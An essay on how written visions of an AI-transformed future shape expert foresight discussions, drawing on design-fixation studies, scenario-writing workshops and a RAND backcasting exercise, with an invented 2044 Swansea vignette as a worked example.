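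Another chess experiment shows how an example can end one fixation and start another. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, Pertti Saariluoma gave twelve players four problems that they could solve with the smothered mate, then a position that they could solve with the smothered mate or with either of two shorter solutions. Ten of the twelve missed both shorter solutions. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter solutions, and half practised the other. When they saw the position again, each group dropped the smothered mate, found the solution it had just practised and missed the other.

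A vision could easily have this effect on experts. Suppose a group begins by assuming that income comes from a job. The nurse's story makes that assumption hard to keep, so the group discusses her monthly payment, who sets it and what to tax. The story could instead have shown people living on shares in companies, or on free housing and food with very little money, but the group may never discuss those possibilities. Participants would feel that the exercise had broadened the discussion, and it would be broader than it was at the start.

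Examples can also make it harder to remember things people already know. Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to recall the names of American states. Those given some names as examples recalled fewer than those given none. If visions of the future have the same effect, one that mentions a city council may make experts less likely to think of churches, unions or armies. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't involve thinking about the future.

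### Three ways to loosen a vision's hold

Showing experts several contrasting visions may not stop them from copying, because what the visions have in common probably matters more than how many there are. In one experiment, 140 children and 60 adults saw different numbers of imaginary animals, all with antennae, four legs and a tail, and then drew their own. Children who saw more examples were more likely to draw antennae. Older children and adults drew more original animals when they had seen fewer examples. Four visions that all assume working governments and national borders might therefore strengthen those assumptions. The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs have a similar problem, since they all include displaced workers.

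Contrasting visions should help only if they differ on the assumption the group takes for granted. If the organiser wants experts to question where income comes from, each vision should have a different source of income. None of these experiments tested examples that contradict one another, so this remedy is plausible but has no direct evidence.

The group can also ask what principle is behind a detail. Leeds taxes computing power, perhaps because computing now produces most of the wealth and people without wages need a claim on it. The group can then look for other ways to give people a claim, such as public ownership of the data centres or a share issued to everyone at birth. They can go further and ask whether people would need money at all. If they keep making the principle more abstract, they will end up back at "AI does most paid work", so the useful level of abstraction is somewhere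 in between.

This remedy has the most evidence. Besides the work by Ward, Patterson and Sifonis, *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* tested the effect of telling people to diverge from an example, and reports that specific and abstract examples had opposite effects on fixation. But abstraction can vary in more than one way. *The effect of example abstraction on creativity*, by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, notes that examples can help or harm creativity, and separates the form in which people see an example from how general it is. The experimenters in these studies also supplied the abstraction, through the example or the instructions, whereas experts who have just read a story would have to extract the principle themselves and might extract the wrong one.

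The organiser could also ask experts what the vision gets wrong, since people seem better at avoiding faults they find for themselves. Jansson and Smith found that telling people to avoid particular faults didn't stop them from repeating those faults. Cherickal Viswanathan found that building physical models could help designers avoid the bad features of a flawed example, although this depended on their experience. Sheridan and Reingold's players also avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

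Working out the consequences of a detail in a vision is the closest equivalent to building a model. Asking experts what is wrong with the story will probably produce general scepticism about AI. It is better to ask what happens to the nurse's payment when the biggest data centre in Leeds moves to Bradford. If the city can't pay, the group has found a fault that it can't easily ignore. However, working on one vision for too long is risky. Cherickal Viswanathan also found that the more time designers spent building models of their first ideas, the more they stuck to variations on them. An expert who has spent the morning repairing the Leeds tax might be equally reluctant to drop it.

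Warning people about fixation takes less effort than any of these. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, tested teaching teams about fixation as one of two remedies, using three of Jansson and Smith's design problems. The study had only twelve teams of master's students, too few to support firm conclusions. The chess experts' guesses are a reason to doubt that a warning is enough, because people who could see both solutions still expected most of their peers to avoid the trap.

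An organiser with time for only one of these should probably ask for the principle. But none of these experiments involved experts discussing a society changed by AI, and an unusual welfare system is much harder to judge than an unusual bicycle rack.

### Three stories about personalised media

The closest evidence from discussions of AI comes from a study of members of the public. *How do we speak about algorithms and algorithmic media futures* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a citizens' council on media that adapts to each viewer. The council, part of a research programme that the University of Surrey ran with the BBC, met in three rounds. Groups of four to eight people gathered in Guildford, Woking and Manchester for the first two, and everyone met online for the last.

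In the first round, which used no vignettes, participants talked about recommendations that had felt right or wrong and about how companies used their data. A month later, the researchers brought an illustrated booklet with three vignettes. In the first, an older woman with poor sight and hearing could have larger subtitles and less background noise, but struggles with the controls. In the second, someone confused by election coverage can get news chosen to show what the election means for their own community, but may see less of everything else. In the third, two young people choose music together. One has let the system learn his tastes for years, while the other worries about her privacy and about having her choices narrowed.

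The stories gave people something definite to react to. A participant from Manchester thought of her mother, who is blind in one eye. Another, from Guildford, described spending two hours helping a friend with learning difficulties get back into his bank account, which moved the discussion from sight and hearing to a disability the booklet hadn't mentioned. The most useful contribution came from a musician in Woking, who asked what happens to new artists when the system has too little data to recommend them. The researchers hadn't anticipated this problem or seen it in the literature.

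Participants also discussed what ought to happen. They wanted developers to make simpler controls, and one said that people shouldn't be able to filter the news to suit their beliefs. Another called for a "trusted watchdog" over media companies. The researchers think that writing about a third person helped participants consider what would be good for others as well as for themselves.

It's difficult to say how much of this the vignettes caused, because no group went through the three rounds without them. Das and colleagues report, for instance, that participants had a wider idea of private data after the third vignette than in the first session, when they mostly mentioned things like bank details, addresses and dates of birth. But by then they had also had a month to think and a second discussion, either of which could have widened their idea of private data.

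The researchers acknowledge that vignettes prime people and "inevitably impose a frame", and that their own vignettes reduced a wide range of ethical questions to risks, benefits and practicalities. Consistent with this, people talked about access after the story about access and about echo chambers after the story about news. They talked much less about whether the BBC should personalise anything at all.

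The council's participants also made the technology concrete by connecting it to their own parents, partners and phones, which differs from what organisers usually want from a vision of 2045. This is a good way to discover how a system already in development could fail people. It doesn't show that a story can get anyone to abandon present-day concepts, and these stories worked by drawing on the present.

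Such participants are better stand-ins for experts on some questions than on others. They knew too little about how the technology worked, and the stories gave them the knowledge they lacked. An AI engineer reading the same booklet would already have a detailed picture of personalisation and might spend the session correcting the text. The benefit that Das and colleagues found could therefore be much smaller for experts in their own subject. The risk of copying is more likely to apply to experts too, since it was found among students and, with less evidence, among professional engineers.

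But few experts stay within their own subject when they discuss a society changed by AI. The engineer who corrects the booklet on recommendation systems may know no more than the participants in Woking about how a city would pay its residents if most of them had no wages, yet the others in the room may assume she does.

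## How a short vision is written

An engineer, an economist and a union official share little knowledge that would help them discuss a city without wages, so the vision they read has to be short enough for everyone to finish and specific enough for each of them to find something to dispute. The writer chooses the vision's length, its date and the person whose point of view it follows. The writer also decides how much of the mechanism to explain, how different the world is from today's, and whether the future is wanted, feared or a mix of both.

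### What nine sentences have to settle

Take the premise that AI does most paid work. The following vision, invented for illustration, builds on it in about 150 words:

> On 1 March 2044, Dilys Pugh, sixty-one, sits in her kitchen in Swansea and divides her household's computing allowance. She rents two-thirds of it to a shipping company, which pays for food and heating. Her grandson wants the rest for a film he is making, and she wants it for the system that monitors her heart. Nobody on the street has had an employer since 2037, when the last insurer closed its office. The allowance comes from the water board, which took shares in the local data centres as payment for cooling them. The Okafors next door get half as much because they moved to Swansea after the register closed. On Thursday Dilys will sit on the panel that can reopen it, and she has promised Mrs Okafor her vote, although every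 name the panel adds will make her own allowance smaller.

To write each sentence, the writer had to settle something that the premise leaves open:

| Sentence | Assumption it forces into the open |
|---|---|
| Dilys divides up the allowance | Households, not individuals, have a claim on what AI produces |
| She rents out two-thirds of it | Computing power is still scarce, and food and heating still cost money |
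| The film or her heart | Nobody guarantees medical care, and people make films even though AI could |
| No employer since 2037 | Whole streets lost paid work, so the people who still have it live elsewhere |
| The water board's shares | Income depends on who controlled something the data centres needed |
| The Okafors get half | Somebody decides who belongs to a place, and newcomers lose out |
| The panel on Thursday | People, not AI systems, decide who gets what |
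| Every new name costs her | The total isn't growing fast enough to make sharing painless |
| The promised vote | Panel members can have a personal stake, and neighbours can lobby them |

None of these assumptions follows from the premise, so an expert can object to any of them. An economist who expects computing to become as cheap as tap water will reject the second sentence and then have to say what Dilys would live on instead.

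The sentence about the water board matters most, because without it the allowance would just be a basic income. It is also the easiest to attack, because a company rich enough to build data centres would surely rather pay its water bill in cash than give up shares. Perhaps the board was the only supplier and could refuse. If so, the writer should say that or leave the water board out.

The table can't show assumptions about questions the vision doesn't address, such as who governs Wales, whether the AI systems do what their owners want, or how people live in countries without data centres. The vision also reuses institutions of the 2020s (rent, shares, a register and a panel) in new roles, much as Ward's students adapted a hammer for aliens with no arms.

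### Length, date and viewpoint

A vision of this length has room for one household and one quarrel. SCRIPTS's *AI Futures in Tension* (2026), a story that the journalist Jens Lubbadeh wrote after a workshop in Berlin, is roughly a thousand words long. Two teenage football captains from different parts of the city meet after a match in 2036 and talk about two kinds of school, a campaign against a data centre, water shortages and robot buses. Most experts could find their own subject in the story, but a group with one afternoon can't discuss all these topics. A longer text also gives participants more details to copy.

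The date of a vision determines what the people in it can remember. Dilys was forty-three in 2026, so she probably had a job once and can find her allowance strange. If the vision were set in 2090, a woman her age would have grown up with the allowance. If the date is too close to the present, the writer has to explain how so much changed so quickly.

Viewpoint determines which parts of a system the reader notices. *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026) describes books in which novelists work with scientists and policy experts. One of the stories, Andrew Dana Hudson's "Under the Grid", takes place in a Detroit that has built scaffolding for a solar roof. Ingrid helps run the grid. Her mother, Krystal, who is chronically ill, has been using her share of the space above her home to shelter migrating birds, and the homeowners' association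 wants to evict her. Told from the grid's control room, this would be a story about electricity, but through Krystal the reader learns that neighbours enforce the energy policy and can vote against her.

Characters also have motives that a table of driving forces tends to omit. In another story, Carter Meland imagines American families agreeing out of patriotism to keep small sealed containers of nuclear waste at home. Eschrich and colleagues point out that real debates about where to put such waste are usually about jobs, risk and compensation. An expert can find the story absurd and still realise that people discussing compensation have overlooked duty as a motive.

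Two viewpoints let the writer explain the setting without lecturing. In Lubbadeh's story, Miriam's school uses a free AI model called BärKI, which pupils may only use for schoolwork. Susann has the "Platinum version" of a system called Delphi with her all day. Each girl is surprised by what the other takes for granted, so the reader learns how both schools work from their questions. Neither girl is simply better off: Susann has no exams because Delphi assesses her constantly, even at home, while Miriam's class has programmed a booking system for the city's robot buses.

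### How much to explain, and how much to change

According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), writers at the Berlin workshop had to keep their futures plausible and concrete, with "no miracles, no aliens". Yet in Lubbadeh's story a man walks across a lake in "Jesus Boots". The joke does little harm because nothing else in the story depends on how the boots work. Susann's school, however, makes sense only if Delphi can judge pupils reliably without exams, so a group discussing education should ask how Delphi does this. A writer with limited space can leave a gadget unexplained but should explain anything the rest of the future depends on.

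Explaining a mechanism also differs from announcing a verdict. *Dystopian Scenario*, which Hannig (2026) wrote with her team, opens by calling Germany in 2036 a "dehumanised tech dystopia", and the reader can only agree or disagree. Lubbadeh describes the high whistling of the ventilation in Miriam's district, where data centres run day and night. Miriam then notices that Susann's district has no data centre. A reader can ask who decided that, and learn from the story that residents campaigned against one five years earlier.

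Deciding how far to depart from today is harder, because familiar details make a vision readable but also encourage experts to keep thinking in terms of the present. A reasonable compromise is to change the one assumption that the group most needs to question and show how that change affects daily life. The Swansea vision changes where income comes from and leaves families, neighbours and illness much as they are. If the organiser wanted experts to question whether humans would still make political decisions, the writer would have to remove the panel, and Dilys could live on an ordinary pension. The drawback is that whatever the writer keeps will look more permanent than it should.

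### Drafting against critics

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, uses a method based on criticism in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). A writer drafts a "vignette", asks others to comment on its realism, revises it, and repeats the process until the objections subside. Critics are needed because writers rarely notice the weakest part of their own stories. The vignettes are mostly short histories of the future, so they cover how the world changes as well as what life is like afterwards.

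The group lists five purposes. It wants to check that abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version, especially claims about human extinction and proposals for avoiding it. It also wants to help people develop better intuitions by thinking futures through, notice themes that recur across stories, illustrate a wide range of plausible futures so that people think about them with less bias, and produce a collection others can use.

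*Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* is the call for a two-day online session that Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised in June 2021. It gives examples of useful criticism, such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a request that a writer say more about why and how twenty nations in a story promise not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views, and they could come just to criticise.

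One reader answered the call with a vignette in which AI becomes able to generate irresistible ideologies. Ideologues take over universities, society struggles to make good computer chips, and people eventually lose the ideology-generating technology because its inventors never shared it widely. A critic could ask why nobody else invented it during the many years the story covers. To answer, the writer would have to make a claim about how hard such an AI is to build.

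The method serves the first purpose well. Someone who believes in an international agreement on AI has to write down who signs it, and may find that they can't. The method is less suited to reducing bias, since AI Impacts says it has no systematic way of choosing which futures people write about. Comments on realism may narrow the range further, because critics judge realism by what they know, and a writer can satisfy them by making the future more like the present. Asking critics which step fails, instead of whether the result seems likely, would help.

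Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario AI 2027, put more weight on prediction. In *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* he describes an event where participants first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They then reviewed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. For each scenario, they supposed that events had followed it up to a given stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive, how likely AI was to disempower humanity, and how likely a good future was. The last session was for free discussion and more revision.

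Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they already wanted to do. The survey measured satisfaction, not whether anyone's thinking improved. People who already wanted to write scenarios are also not typical of experts at a foresight exercise.

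The format may also have made the discussion worse. A commenter on Lifland's post had run a modified version with Romeo Dean for a group called AISST. It began with two hours of reading and discussion, followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and talking in small groups. They dropped the questions about how probable participants found one another's scenarios, and thought this was an improvement. They also added forecasts for seven measures of AI performance, which was too many for the time available.

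Writing down a mechanism with numbers has one clear advantage, which is that other people can check them. A reader of one scenario from Lifland's workshop worked out how much computation 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a month, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip and half of that speed in practice:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That was close to an outside estimate of the computation used to train Google's Gemini Ultra model, 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could use a similar calculation to work out whether Swansea would close its register to newcomers.

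### Who does the writing

Participants wrote their own scenarios in Lifland's workshop, but researchers use this approach less often than they could. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from a decade of work on emerging technologies. In 21 of them, participants could only rank options, give feedback or do something similar, and in 19 of those 21, only experts wrote the scenarios. Participants had real authority over the process and its outcome in five papers, and non-experts wrote the scenarios in all five. In one of these studies, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what technology might help them.

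An organiser who writes the vision can aim it at a particular assumption and ensure that everyone discusses the same text. But the group then has less reason to care about the result, and the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center readily rejected futures that somebody else had written. The range of visions also depends on what the organiser thinks of. Barnett and colleagues quote two researchers who complain that such scenarios centre on wealthy white people in rich countries. In about a third of the papers, researchers tried to avoid this by observing a community or listening to its members before writing the scenarios themselves.

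Novelists bring a wider range of motives and situations, and they are better at making people want to read on. They also tend to value ambiguity, which can help or hinder discussion in a meeting. In Carter Scholz's "Vanguard 2.0", another of the Arizona stories, a technician who clears debris from orbit suspects that his billionaire employer has a secret plan, and Scholz never confirms it. Readers can argue at length about the employer's plans, but a group that needs to discuss who should govern space may prefer a story that makes clear what he did.

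In the Arizona projects, authors and experts work together in small teams, usually starting with a workshop. Levent's *Stories for the Future* describes a workshop that also brought technical and creative experts together. Working this way takes far more effort than writing a page. Each Arizona book has roughly 15 to 30 contributors. Eschrich and colleagues admit that these contributors tend to be richer than average and to come from universities and other high-status institutions. They didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's mind.

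When participants write, they have to make all the decisions in the table above themselves, which is probably why Lifland's group valued writing. But they may not have the skill or time to work out a whole society. Worldbuilding, a practice from fiction and game design, helps by having them work on the parts of a future until they fit together. Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces a free course, made with the Future of Life Institute, on how AI affects technology, governance, economics and everyday life. The guest lecturers listed by elteerkers on the Effective Altruism Forum include Anton Korinek on the economy, Glen Weyl on governance, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer on long-range thinking.

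This method makes missing parts obvious. A worldbuilder who had to fill in governance for Swansea would see at once that nobody has decided who runs Wales. It also takes longer and may be less flexible, since changing one part of a finished world means reworking the others. The course asks for hopeful futures, so it leaves out much of the range of possible futures. Its announcement, *Worldbuilding Hopeful AI Futures*, recommends the course mainly for outreach and education and says it probably won't teach much to people who already worry about AI.

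Language models could in principle let participants shape a vision without having to write it. Persson, Amann and colleagues tried this in *Co-Creating the Future with AI* with ten managers from a municipal energy and environment company in Borås, Sweden, who were planning the city's recycling. The managers formed two groups, and each group chose a direction for seven trends, such as whether products would contain simpler or more complex materials. While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator gave their choices to ChatGPT, which wrote a scenario of 2045 for each group to discuss and help revise.

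Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership (an average of 3.8 out of 5) and that ChatGPT had added value (4.3). No comparison group made scenarios without ChatGPT, so the ratings don't show whether it made a difference. Three of the six chose the scenario they had helped create as the best picture of the future. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it, but random choices among the four scenarios would have produced only one or two such answers, and six people are too few to settle the question.

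The managers chose the trends for their scenario, *Tough match*, but left ChatGPT to write how those trends would lead to particular results, which is the part experts most need to argue about. In *Tough match*, private companies handle most waste, and this leads to poor coordination and inefficiency. Before the workshop, the researchers had used ChatGPT to write another scenario, *The circular evolution*, from a list that included the same trend. In that scenario, private control gives companies a reason to design products that are easier to recycle. Neither consequence was in the lists. ChatGPT added both, apparently to fit the mood of the other trends.

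One scenario did start a discussion, because ChatGPT had presented as good news a trend that some managers thought was bad. Persson and colleagues also worry that models recombine existing text and so extend the past into the future. The ready-made scenarios came from ChatGPT 3.5. Current models write much better prose, but that could make it harder to notice that nobody has examined a scenario's mechanism. It would be safer to ask a model for ten different consequences of private waste collection and let the managers decide which they believe. Only two of the 59 papers in the computing review used scenarios written by language models, so there is little experience to go on.

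### Why hopeful futures come out dull

Some kinds of future are harder to write than others. At the Berlin workshop in May 2026, 17 people split into groups to invent a wanted, a feared and a mixed future, and SCRIPTS reports that the wanted one was perhaps the hardest. The feared one, which made the audience laugh, began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended at an Olympic opening ceremony on giant screens, since Berlin had again failed to get the real Games. Feared futures come with conflict and jokes, and a writer can invent one by making an existing problem worse.

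In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, Hermann (2026) describes coaching the group that had to invent a desirable future. She had seen earlier workshops produce clichés, such as flying cars and household robots, or futures that relied on people unrealistically making the right decision whenever they had enough information. In both cases, the writers avoided saying how people with different interests would get along. Her group also had to devise political reforms before it could imagine anything pleasant. Its reforms were to break up monopolies, share out technology companies' profits and introduce a basic income, ideas that reminded the workshop's reporter of the 1970s.

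Hermann's remedy was to have the group list uses of AI that its members wanted, such as fairer healthcare and help in dealing with public offices, and then sketch a typical day for a teenager named Kai. One participant said he had never thought so positively about the future. Hermann sees this as a success, and it was one for a workshop meant to give people hope.

Kai's day seems less useful as material for experts. In Hermann's summary, Kai's society has meaningful relationships and active civic participation, which nobody would object to. The most promising detail is in the workshop report, where AI removes so much bureaucracy that the city builds a skate park in record time. Planning rules often protect somebody, perhaps a neighbour who wants quiet or a family that needs the land for housing. Including that neighbour in the story would give readers something to disagree about, and the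 future could still be a good one.

A future that mixes good and bad makes this easier, because the writer doesn't have to keep it hopeful. Lubbadeh gives each girl something the other might want. Dilys, in Swansea, has enough to live on but also has a reason to vote against her neighbours.

### Whether such writing is idle

Even a well-written vision may waste experts' time. Critics of anticipatory ethics, which looks for a technology's moral problems before they occur, say that discussing powerful future AI repeats the industry's publicity and distracts from people whom AI harms today. They also say that such work tends to treat technology as the only cause of social change and has a poor record of prediction. Another objection, which applies especially to remote futures, is that speculation rarely recommends a specific action and becomes unnecessary once better evidence arrives.

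The philosopher Seth Lazar replies that speculation should stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and today's social, political and economic structures. Within that range, people can ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if AI gained a particular ability, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, a few large platform companies already have great power over their users, so Lazar expects AI agents that carry out long tasks to concentrate power further. He treats this as a hazard that designers can reduce. He also credits early warnings about biased algorithms with limiting the harm those algorithms did, although it's hard to measure harm that didn't happen.

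This answers the complaint about prediction fairly well, because a vision also asks what would follow if something were true. But it conflicts with the main reason for giving experts a vision. Lazar limits speculation by holding today's institutions fairly steady, while the Swansea vision is meant to get experts to stop relying on them.

Lazar leaves some room for visions of a transformed society. He suspects that even AI that changes every sector lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a world that is still recognisable. He accepts that experts disagree about this. For such futures, he thinks explaining how AI would change existing structures is more defensible than just imagining life a decade later.

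By that standard, the Swansea vision needs to explain the water board's deal better. The board would have had to make its deal before the data centres opened, while it could still refuse to supply them. A group could then ask which public bodies are negotiating with data-centre companies today, and whether any have asked for shares.

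## Working backwards from a vision in a group of experts

In backcasting, a group starts from a described future, works out what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until it reaches something people could do now. In the Swansea vision, Dilys's panel can reopen the register only because somebody closed it. The register exists to share out an allowance, the allowance comes from the water board's shares, and the board could demand shares only while the data centres still needed its agreement. Group members can dispute each of these links. The last step is to ask which public bodies could bargain with data-centre companies today.

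In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and assumed that analysts would apply it to national environmental and development problems. The Cynefin Co (2012), a consultancy, traces the method to energy policy and sustainable development in Scandinavia. Backcasting suits these fields because people often agree on a goal, such as an economy that doesn't burn coal, but don't know how to reach it. The method usually produces a timeline. In teaching slides by MOVA (2025), students draw the stepping stones to a best-case future, then explain why that future is realistic and the path to it feasible.

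One practical reason Lempert and colleagues give for starting at the end is that possible paths multiply as people look further ahead. Suppose one of three things could happen in each of the four five-year periods between 2025 and 2045. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible histories, too many to discuss in an afternoon. If only nine of them end in the vision, the group can discuss those nine. But ignoring the other 72 doesn't make them less likely, so the group can't use backcasting to judge how likely the vision is.

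The other reason is that backcasting gives people an anchor other than the present. This helps only if the desired future differs from the present. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises organisers to map the range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, because otherwise the desired future can turn out to be just an extension of the present.

Backcasting also changes the question from what will probably happen to what people want and how to get it. Saglietti (2026), citing Robinson, says that futures are a matter of choice as well as likelihood. Lempert and colleagues worry that forecasting the most likely future makes people passive. The drawback of backcasting is that a group has to want the future it starts from, or at least be willing to pretend that it does.

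### Two futures for twelve people

RAND and the Long Run Institute tested the method on AI at RAND's Washington office on 12 June 2024. The Institute's staff supplied the history. The 12 participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to one of the organisers. The day lasted seven hours, but the small groups were scheduled to spend only two of them backcasting, one in the morning and one in the afternoon.

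The organisers usually prefer to start from a future that participants already support. An earlier RAND study of road safety, for instance, brought together people committed to ending all traffic deaths in the United States. Nobody in the AI workshop had a comparable goal, and the organisers had no time to write one, so they sent everyone two visions of 2045, each two pages long.

The first vision, *Rising Choir*, came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a project of the Foresight Institute. Early-career AI professionals built its world, and RAND staff edited the text with ChatGPT. In it, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers people's opinions and proposes compromises on everything from drinking fountains to international treaties. Humanoid robots outnumber people two to one and do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. Everyone has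 a right to computing power and a basic income. A woman called Sofía works as a "Calibrator", adjusting household robots to look after unusual plants or cook traditional dishes.

RAND staff wrote the second vision, *The Singularis*, to balance the first with a less decentralised world, and edited it with Claude. In it, people with AI and cybernetic enhancements live in harmony with unenhanced people. AI systems allocate resources, and citizens either vote on issues themselves or delegate their votes. Everyone works ten hours a week on community projects. Aidhan, who is enhanced, helps run urban farms. He then meets his unenhanced friend Nedd, an ecology teacher, at a café, and they end the day at a festival.

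Each group received one of the visions and played the writers of a 2045 bestseller explaining how AI had enabled human flourishing, to the surprise of people who remembered what everyone expected in 2025. They had to describe the key actions between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or got in the way. They also had to cover technology, values and community, and the economy and its institutions. When the groups came back together, a well-known journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each as if for a media appearance.

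The role was well chosen because an author of a history has to explain how the events happened and can't object that they won't. A journalist can also ask about any step the author skipped. Even so, the participants spent much of the first hour out of role.

### A morning of objections

The *Rising Choir* group mostly criticised V.O.I.C.E. Participants pointed out that one organisation runs TikTok, which already shapes public opinion, whereas V.O.I.C.E. was supposed to have come from radical decentralisation. They doubted that such a tool would value expert knowledge or allocate resources efficiently. They asked how one platform could work across countries with different rules on data, speech and monopolies. They also questioned the economic growth, noting that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060, so either robots would have to make up for the missing workers or economic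 weight would have to shift to younger regions.

The growth figure deserved the attention it got. To grow twentyfold between 2025 and 2045, the world economy would have to grow by about 16% a year (1.16²⁰ ≈ 19.5), compared with roughly 3% a year in recent decades. The vision attributes the faster growth to robots, but doesn't explain which people could afford two of them.

Participants in the *Singularis* group also objected that a ten-hour week might not suit people who get satisfaction from work or whose sense of fulfilment depends on the status it brings. This is an objection to the vision itself, so planning how to reach it would not resolve the disagreement. A road-safety group wouldn't have had this problem, because nobody objects to ending traffic deaths.

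But this group also built a path, which began with patients who demand AI enhancements as treatments for chronic illness or disability. Regulators approve the treatments one at a time, until they gradually give patients abilities that no healthy person has. Participants then asked who would pay, who would decide which enhancements to allow, and what would happen if some enhancements made people better criminals. They noted that sport already has such rules, since athletes may control their diets closely but may not take growth hormone.

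Lempert and colleagues say the morning produced "relatively familiar pathways" and criticism of the visions. That description is a little unfair to the medical route, which starts with an ordinary hospital appointment and ends with a new kind of person. This route is close to what backcasting should produce, and the group found it before anyone had presented the history.

How the visions are written probably explains some of the criticism. *Rising Choir* claims that V.O.I.C.E. has created an "era of radical acceptance" and reduced cultural clashes, but it doesn't describe any clash or how the tool settled it. *The Singularis* promises harmony between the enhanced and the unenhanced and illustrates it with two friends at a café. Such general claims give a group little to work backwards from. If *Rising Choir* had described a town that lost a vote on V.O.I.C.E. and obeyed the result anyway,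 the group could have asked why.

The morning also gives some reason to doubt that backcasting moves people's anchor. Both groups had a fixed future, instructions to treat it as past and an hour to work, but one still spent much of its time discussing TikTok, American policy and China. The organisers had expected some difficulty, so they had planned a history lesson at lunch.

### Whether history made the difference

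The Long Run Institute's staff presented three case studies over lunch, and the groups then returned to their visions for another hour. The *Rising Choir* group discussed how to rebuild twentieth-century institutions. Participants cited Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources without orders from a central state. They imagined a global commons with rules very different from those of national governments, citing cryptocurrency as an early example, and called for new measures of human well-being. They also described how their future might come about: a political or economic shock causes a backlash, new values gain support, and people use technology to organise without central control. They recognised that the same shock could lead to a much worse future.

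According to Lempert and colleagues, both groups moved on from criticising assumptions and took a broader view, consistent with case studies that show how different the past was from the present. They say the history appeared to play an important role in this shift.

The afternoon's topics support part of this. The *Singularis* group discussed whether regulation had killed innovation in the railways, and how to align "markets of the mind", a phrase from the title of the third case study. In the closing session, participants discussed monopolies, boom-and-bust investment and the decline of government research relative to private research. All of these were in the case studies, so the lunchtime presentation very likely influenced the discussions.

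It is less clear whether the history broadened the discussion. The *Singularis* group spent the morning on the boundary between medicine and enhancement. In the afternoon it arguably moved closer to the present, discussing licensing rules that might favour large companies, the amount of capital AI firms need, and the government's shortage of technical staff. These subjects are important, but they were already being discussed in Washington in 2024 and have little to do with a society where some people have enhanced minds.

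Even the *Rising Choir* group became more cautious in one respect. The organisers had brought in history partly because they feared that AI's changes could be too large to imagine. But after discussing railways, telegraphs and the cotton gin, the group argued that AI wouldn't be as transformational as some people expect. It may turn out to be right.

There are also several other reasons why the afternoon might have differed:

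- Participants were attempting the same task for the second time. They had already made their objections, and repeating them would have been dull.
- They had explained their first attempt to a journalist and heard the other group do the same.
- The workshop description told them to revise their pathways "drawing on these historical case studies", so talking about history was part of the assignment.
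- The description also told them to look for near-term steps that different pathways had in common. This would push any group towards policy.

The organisers had sent out the 30 pages of historical case studies before the day, so the lunchtime presentation wasn't the first time participants had been given the history. Anyone who had read the case studies had already received the supposed remedy by the morning, but still criticised the visions. Perhaps few people had read them, or perhaps a talk works better than a document, but it's impossible to tell from the workshop which explanation is right.

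The published account may also make the contrast neater than it was. It is a summary from notes, and some of it seems to have been written long after the workshop. The description of the *Singularis* group's afternoon cites DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI can be cheap to develop, but the Chinese company's low costs became widely known only in January 2025.

A similar shift seems to have happened in an exercise described in Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), where participants responded to a scenario in which AI could replace effectively every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about unemployment insurance, basic income and retraining, and left asking what people's participation in the economy is for. This account is also an organiser's impression, but it mentions no historical cases, which makes it easier to believe that time with a disturbing scenario is enough to cause such a shift.

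Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they made no formal evaluation. They suggest surveys before and after, analysis of what participants say, and a comparison between workshops with and without the case studies. The comparison matters most. Some groups would hear about the industrial revolution at lunch, while others would hear an equally long talk about something irrelevant. All the groups would then revise their pathways under identical instructions, and people who didn't know which talk each group had heard would rate the transcripts. Such a study would need many groups, because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one observation. The RAND workshop had only two groups, and both heard the history.

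### What past cases can loosen

There is still a good argument for using history, whatever caused the shift in Washington. A past case shows a society that did reorganise itself, whereas an expert can dismiss an invented vision of one that might. The first case study describes British handloom weavers, whose real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820 as factories with power looms replaced them. By some estimates, wages in general took about 70 years from the start of industrialisation to catch up with productivity, although more recent work suggests a shorter delay. The case study then follows the political response, including trade unions, socialist parties and, between the world wars, fascism.

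An expert asked in 1820 what should happen to the weavers would easily have thought of a ban on the looms or help from the parish, but not of a mass political party organised by workers, since Britain's Labour Party was eighty years away. This example can remind a group that keeps proposing job guarantees for 2045 that the eventual response may be an institution nobody has yet thought of.

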